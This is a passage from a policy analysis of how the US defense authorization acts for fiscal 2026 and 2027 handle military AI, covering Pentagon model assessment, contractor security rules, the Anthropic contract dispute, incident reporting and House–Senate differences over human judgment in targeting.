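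The committee continues until December 31, 2027, eleven months after its report is due. It could use that time to carry out its recommendations, but the law assigns it no further tasks, so members of Congress would have to keep asking about its work. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks, who co-chaired HASC's Future of Defense Task Force while in the House, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to request a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days.

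### Testing models and securing contractors

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act concerns the AI that the department already uses. It creates a team, led by the CDAO, to write a standard method for assessing models. The method must cover performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models the department is considering and set up a process for approving new uses. The timetable is long:

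- June 1, 2026: the department must have set up the team
- January 1, 2027: it must have named officials to lead on particular subjects
- June 1, 2027: the team must finish the assessment method
- January 1, 2028: the department must finish assessing its major AI systems
- December 31, 2030: the team disbands

AI companies release new leading models many times a year, so the department could adopt and replace several before the first assessments are due. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its purchasing processes so it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how those revisions would fit with guidelines the team might not finish until much later.

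They also criticize the wording of the law, which tells the team to create "governance structures" and to set levels of assessment by "ultimate use case-based risk" but defines neither phrase. The law does define a "major" AI system as one with at least 500 users in the department each year, excluding systems that the department uses only for research, development or testing and has not deployed.

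This definition is the provision's weakest part, because the number of users is a poor measure of danger. It covers a chatbot that helps thousands of employees write memos but not a targeting tool used by forty analysts, even though an error in the targeting tool could kill people. The law requires the department to assess only major systems by 2028. The department can still assess smaller ones, and the team's method may end up covering some of them.

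Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act orders physical and digital security standards for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The standards must address dangers such as disloyal employees, tampering and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. The department must then amend its purchasing regulations, or take similar action, so that the standards bind contractors. Of the three sections, this one affects private companies most directly. It also requires the department to weigh the standards' security benefits against how much they would slow AI development, which gives officials a legal basis for choosing lighter rules.

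### How much discretion the Pentagon should have

Writing the law this loosely is defensible. A performance threshold that made sense in December 2025 might be useless a year later, and Congress would have to pass another act to change it. Agencies sometimes miss deadlines because Congress set them too early. The Pentagon knows more than Congress about how its units use AI, and one standard would hardly suit both a maintenance scheduler and a missile defense system. Basumallik and colleagues accept part of this argument and compare section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act to California and New York laws that require AI developers to report on their practices without setting fixed technical standards.

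How well this works depends on the department's priorities. In a January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment." The strategy also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with anything that slowed AI adoption. Kraus concludes that the department may apply the assessment method with less emphasis on safety than the law's text suggests. Congress and the executive branch agree more about cybersecurity, which Hegseth has included in his account of responsible AI.

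Vague terms can be useful if HASC checks how the department interprets them, and section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the department to brief the defense committees within 30 days of major milestones. The 500-user threshold is harder to defend, because Congress chose it and better briefings will not make the rule cover smaller systems.

Little public evidence shows whether the department is keeping to the timetable. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that the department had set up the steering committee by April 1 or that the committee had met. The department may still have met the deadline, since the law did not require it to announce either step. The assessment team and a progress report on the contractor rules were both due in June. The department answers to the committees on both, not to the public, so HASC may know much more than it has disclosed.

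### What came from the House

The draft that HASC's CITI subcommittee prepared for the fiscal 2026 bill is a partial guide to what the House contributed. It had three sections under AI: the security of AI and machine learning, a trial of data-enabled fleet maintenance, and generative AI for national defense. None of these section headings appears in the AI subtitle of the final act.

Some of the ideas survived in other sections of the fiscal 2026 act. Section 1512 orders a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems, the same subject as the House's security section. Section 1515 adds AI to the cybersecurity training of defense personnel and closely follows another heading in the House draft. Section 350 sets up trials of AI for maintaining ground vehicles and resembles the fleet maintenance proposal, though the Senate may have had a similar idea.

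The steering committee seems to have come from both chambers' bills. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, traces it to section 1626 of the Senate bill and section 235 of the House bill. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on SASC, had introduced a separate bill, *S. 2604* (2025), for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with the same April 1 deadline. The final name is broader, but the committee's duties still reflect the Senate's interest in AGI.

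CITI's draft had no heading on model assessment, contractor security or "sandboxes," the isolated computing environments where staff can experiment with AI under section 1534 of the fiscal 2026 act. This is weak evidence that the Senate wrote these provisions, because House members could have added similar text at markup or on the floor. If the Senate did write them, it supplied many of the act's provisions for overseeing AI, while HASC's own draft concentrated on security, training and maintenance.

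Other parts of the law had little to do with either armed services committee's usual work. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which the Treasury Department will enforce, restricts American investment in Chinese AI and other sensitive technologies. The intelligence part requires agencies to track the safety and fairness of their AI. As Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* notes, it also bars them from making vendors alter models to favor particular viewpoints. Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 act, by contrast, deals directly with defense. It bans the Defense Department from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism.

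### The attempt to ban state AI laws

In late 2025, after both chambers had passed their defense bills, Republican leaders tried to use the compromise version to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The proposal was not specific to the military, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July to remove a similar ban from Trump's tax and spending bill.

Trump supported the proposed ban on state AI laws, arguing that the United States would lose its lead in AI if companies needed approval from 50 states. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was among those who considered putting it in the defense bill. Members of both parties opposed it, and in early December Scalise conceded that the bill was not the best place for it. The text released on December 7 left the ban out, despite support from Trump and what MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, called "key congressional Republicans."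 Four days later, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

The House vote on the compromise helps explain why the leaders gave way. The bill passed 312 to 112, with 197 Republicans and 115 Democrats in favor, according to *$900 Billion NDAA* (2025), an article on Military.com. It needed 213 votes, 16 more than the Republicans supplied. In the Senate, Republicans would also have needed Democratic votes to reach the 60 required to end debate. A ban that lost the support of most Democrats and some Republicans could have defeated the defense bill.

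Party leaders still had considerable power over what HASC had written. Months after HASC had voted, they could open the negotiations to a subject that belonged to other committees, and members could not amend the result. They used the same stage to settle a dispute among Republicans over requiring the FBI to disclose investigations of federal candidates. That requirement, which Fox News' *Congress unveils $900B defense bill targeting China tech bans, investment crackdown* describes as a non-defense provision, stayed in the bill.

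The White House could also help keep provisions out of the final bill. The Senate's bill, which passed 77 to 20, included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The White House reportedly resisted the act, and negotiators dropped it.

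## The fiscal 2027 bill: one AI provision followed from draft to floor

The reporting clauses in the fiscal 2024 to 2026 acts left the content of Directive 3000.09 to the Pentagon. For fiscal 2027, HASC proposed to set some of the terms itself. Section 1513 of its CITI subcommittee's print, which appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would require the department to revise the directive and would extend the department's policy on weapons to software that helps officers choose targets. The draft is dated May 19, 2026, five days after CITI's technology hearing.

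### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Three months earlier, a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had become public. Anthropic wanted to keep barring the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement. It argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use and that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the military may carry out. It declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged that decision in court.

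During the dispute, officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. The Financial Services Committee has jurisdiction over that law, so HASC was not the main forum for a response. An amendment on the issue failed in that committee, 16 to 25.

The dispute left open whether a company's contract, the department's own policy or an act of Congress should set the limits. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to push for purchasing standards that apply to all AI developers, so that the department does not write rules in reaction to a dispute with one of them. Anthropic and the Pentagon had argued about both autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. CITI's print had a section on autonomous weapons, but none of its three main AI sections set limits on domestic surveillance.

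### What section 1513 of the fiscal 2027 print would change

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A program that lists targets for officers to approve does not meet that definition, so the directive's senior-level review does not apply to it, even if the officers approve nearly everything on the list.

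Section 1513 of the print would require policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The text gives four examples: operational planning, target development, weaponeering (working out which munitions to use on a target) and recommendations to engage.

*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research group, calling this a "big change." He said the military had relied heavily on such software to plan strikes in the 2026 war with Iran. In conventional planning, people with different expertise check one another's work. Clark said an AI system may consider the same factors, but it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its answer.

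The section does not define its terms, and "materially influence" will be the hardest to apply. A program that ranks targets clearly qualifies, but one that translates intercepted messages might not, even though a bad translation could put the wrong building on a target list. The Pentagon would decide which programs qualify. But the section sets no minimum number of users, so it would cover small targeting tools that fall below the 500-user threshold for mandatory assessment in section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act.

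The new policy would have to sort systems into categories according to their mission, autonomy, human involvement and potential consequences, then set rules for approving and overseeing each category. It would also have to address:

- how operators can intervene in or override a system
- how the department can audit a system's actions and hold people accountable
- how much testing and human training each level of risk requires
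- how to field a system quickly after a material change to its software, model or data
- how to limit the risks of systems with only temporary or conditional permission
- when to review systems and uses that already have approval

The secretary of defense would decide what the policy says about each of these subjects. The May text does not require a person to approve a strike. Its wording also favors speed, since rules for operator intervention must be "realistic and combat-effective" and approval requirements must be "operationally responsive." A secretary who wanted few restrictions could probably write a policy that satisfied every item.

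The department would have to send the defense committees a progress report within 180 days of the bill becoming law and finish the update within a year of that date. It would then have 30 days to brief the committees on its reasons. Through the end of 2032, it would also have to report at least twice a year on which systems and uses it had reviewed, and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. Ongoing operations could continue in the meantime.

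The twice-yearly reports may be the provision's most useful part. The annual reports Congress already receives cover lethal autonomous weapons and end in 2029. The new ones would give HASC its first regular account of the software used to produce target lists, and would continue for three more years.

### Incident reports and faster deployment

Section 1501 of the fiscal 2027 print would create a central program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. An incident could be unintended harm, operation outside approved limits or a serious loss of performance. Near misses would also count if the system's behavior could foreseeably have caused significant harm. For any problem that needed a department-wide response, officials would have to write a corrective plan and confirm that the fixes were in place before operational use continued. The section would protect service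 members, civilian employees and contractors from retaliation for good-faith reports. Congress would receive an unclassified summary each year from 2027 through 2031.

For its definition of AI, this section cites the civilian National AI Initiative Act, not section 238(g) of the fiscal 2019 act.

Section 1512 of the print would have the CDAO build a process for putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The 30-day timeline is an objective, with annual reports on progress, and the process would still have to comply with existing testing rules. The section would not apply to platforms that serve a single program or mission, which probably leaves out many targeting tools.

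The department could have a rapid process for adopting models, with a 30-day goal, before it has settled how to assess them. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act gives it until June 2027 to finish its standard assessment method. Section 1512 of the print names three earlier provisions that the rapid process must work with, but section 1533 of the 2026 act is not among them.

### The June markup

HASC met to mark up the bill on June 4. Members had filed about 900 amendments, more than twice as many as for fiscal 2019. The meeting lasted 14 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate* (2026). Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) describes politically charged debates over the Iran war and other subjects. AI was much less contentious, and the committee adopted CITI's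 print and an en bloc package of amendments to it by voice vote.

The log published by the House Armed Services Committee lists 65 amendments in that package. Four of them, all on AI, came from Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. Other Jacobs amendments failed at the markup, but these four passed without a recorded vote:

- One preserved commanders' existing responsibility for the use of force when they employ autonomous or AI-enabled systems, and called for procedures to identify the responsible person.
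- One added training against overconfidence in AI to section 1513 of the print.
- One made clear that the incident program should record failures in how people and AI work together, including misplaced reliance on AI outputs.
- One required common categories for AI on the shared platforms, including agents, which can carry out tasks on their own.

The amendments on overconfidence address a weakness in the usual case for human control. Just Security, a national security law site, warns that operators may defer to an AI recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, especially under time pressure. An officer who approves targets in seconds could satisfy a rule that a human must approve each strike while adding little judgment. Training may help, but it does not give the officer more time to review each target.

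Two more amendments changed the incident program. Ro Khanna, CITI's ranking member, extended it to "concerning behavior related to AI control." George Whitesides, another California Democrat, required the annual reports to give details of any incident that killed or injured service members.

Much of the rest was directive report language. Brad Finstad, a Minnesota Republican, asked for a briefing by February 4, 2027, on AI that detects and disrupts cyberattacks before intruders break in. Richard McCormick, a Georgia Republican, asked how the department uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and whether it plans to adopt more. Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, requested a report on plans for a national security AI institute.

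The committee approved the bill 44 to 12. Only two members had voted no a year earlier. The voice vote on CITI's print suggests that AI was not the reason for the larger opposition.

### A presidential order and a close House vote

On June 5, the day after HASC's vote, Trump signed the memorandum that also told the Pentagon to buy advanced models faster. It directed the department to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). That deadline fell in early September, well before Congress could finish the bill.

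The order reduced the House provision's practical force. HASC would require a revision within a year of enactment, but the president wanted one much sooner and had already said what direction it should take. If the House text became law, the department would have to check its new directive against the list of required subjects and fill any gaps, but the text would not stop it from loosening its rules first.

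Some House members wanted firmer language. Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, sent the House Rules Committee a proposed amendment on human judgment in the use of lethal force. His proposal shows that the idea had at least some Republican support.

The House passed the bill in July by 216 to 212 (Carter, 2026, *Mike Rogers backs House NDAA as Ndaa passes 216-212*). Smith voted no. The margin is poor evidence of how members felt about military AI, since the $1.15 trillion bill also renamed the Defense Department the Department of War.

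### The Senate's firmer text

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own bill by 18 to 9, a week after the House committee approved its version. The Senate bill's AI provisions would put a rule into law, while the House version mostly asks the Pentagon to write one. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate bill would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and to design and use systems so that commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force."

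The wording about human judgment comes from Directive 3000.09, which has never defined it clearly. SASC's text specifies that operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. It also requires the system to give them enough data to monitor it and keep records of how it selected targets.

| Subject | CITI print, May 2026 | SASC bill, June 2026 |
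|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Pentagon sets rules for human involvement and override | Law requires appropriate judgment and ultimate human responsibility |
| Review of autonomous weapons | Pentagon writes new categories and approval rules | Law makes the existing review process mandatory |
| AI incidents | Reporting program with protection from retaliation | Repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses |
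| Nuclear weapons | Nothing in the three main AI sections | AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate |

The second row matters most for the balance of power because, under SASC's text, the department would need a new act of Congress to weaken or abolish its review of autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal therefore concluded that the Senate language, if it survived, would effectively override Trump's memorandum.

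The Senate version also has gaps. It lacks the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed in a separate bill. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than several other Democratic proposals. It relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to confirm that systems work against enemies who adapt, but the department had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

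The Senate Armed Services Committee (SASC) is open to autonomous weapons. Its text urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the bill would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the committee's summary.

Sources differ on where the language came from. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) attributes it to Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. The Arms Control Association traces most of it to a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, SASC's ranking member, and substantial parts to a bill Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The Republican majority accepted the text into the committee's draft, but Kelly voted against the full bill, citing its cost.

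Supporters of firmer limits preferred the Senate's approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) praised it in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* and complained that the House draft did not strengthen human control. ARI also cites its own poll, in which 75 percent of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. The poll offered leaving those decisions entirely to AI as the alternative, so the result is weak evidence of how much oversight people want. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust safeguards in the final bill.

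One argument for caution in legislating is that legal limits may outlast the problems that justified them. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight." But he feared that controls could constrain it needlessly, and said the hard part would be loosening them promptly as the technology improved. That concern applies more to SASC's bill than to HASC's, which relies on policy that a secretary can revise in weeks. It applies less to requirements such as an off switch or a record of target selection, which a more capable system would still need.

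The House provision clearly covers planning and targeting software, while the Senate's contains firmer rules. A compromise could apply the Senate's standards to the House's wider range of systems, or keep only the House's instruction to update the directive. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, a commentary for the defense publication War on the Rocks, Field (2026) sees both bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

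### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The full Senate appears not to have passed its own version by mid-October. At that point, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with SASC's committee text.

By December the defense bill had become part of a larger negotiation. Government funding was due to expire on December 11. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on December 3 John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took a procedural step toward combining the NDAA with a stopgap spending measure and a farm bill. Thune said the NDAA had "come together" enough to pass if it were attached to another bill. The unresolved questions were about money and a Democratic proposal to block funds for offensive operations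 against Iran.

Negotiators ended the following weekend without a deal on the package, according to Cohen (2026) in *BGOV Budget*. On December 7 lawmakers were still waiting for the text, which Salud Carbajal, a California Democrat on HASC, expected to be released that day. Until it appears, nobody outside the negotiations can say whether the House's provision on Directive 3000.09, the Senate's rule on human judgment or some mixture of the two will become law.

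### A new majority

Democrats won the House in November 2026, so they will oversee whatever Congress passes. Hakeem Jeffries is expected to become speaker on January 3. Even if Republicans had kept the House, Rogers would have needed a waiver from his party's term limit to keep his post. Bacon, who chaired CITI when it wrote the AI sections, did not run for re-election.

Smith is expected to return as chair. He plans to create an oversight subcommittee, which could press the Pentagon on overdue AI reports and on waivers for autonomous weapons. But he did not include AI in the priorities he set out on November 4, the day after the election. The Iran war and a disputed defense budget are also competing for hearing time, so CITI, where Khanna is the senior Democrat, may again do much of the work on AI.

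The Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI must report by January 31, four weeks after the new House convenes. If the House provision on Directive 3000.09 becomes law in December, the department's first progress report will be due by June, around the time HASC usually writes its next bill.
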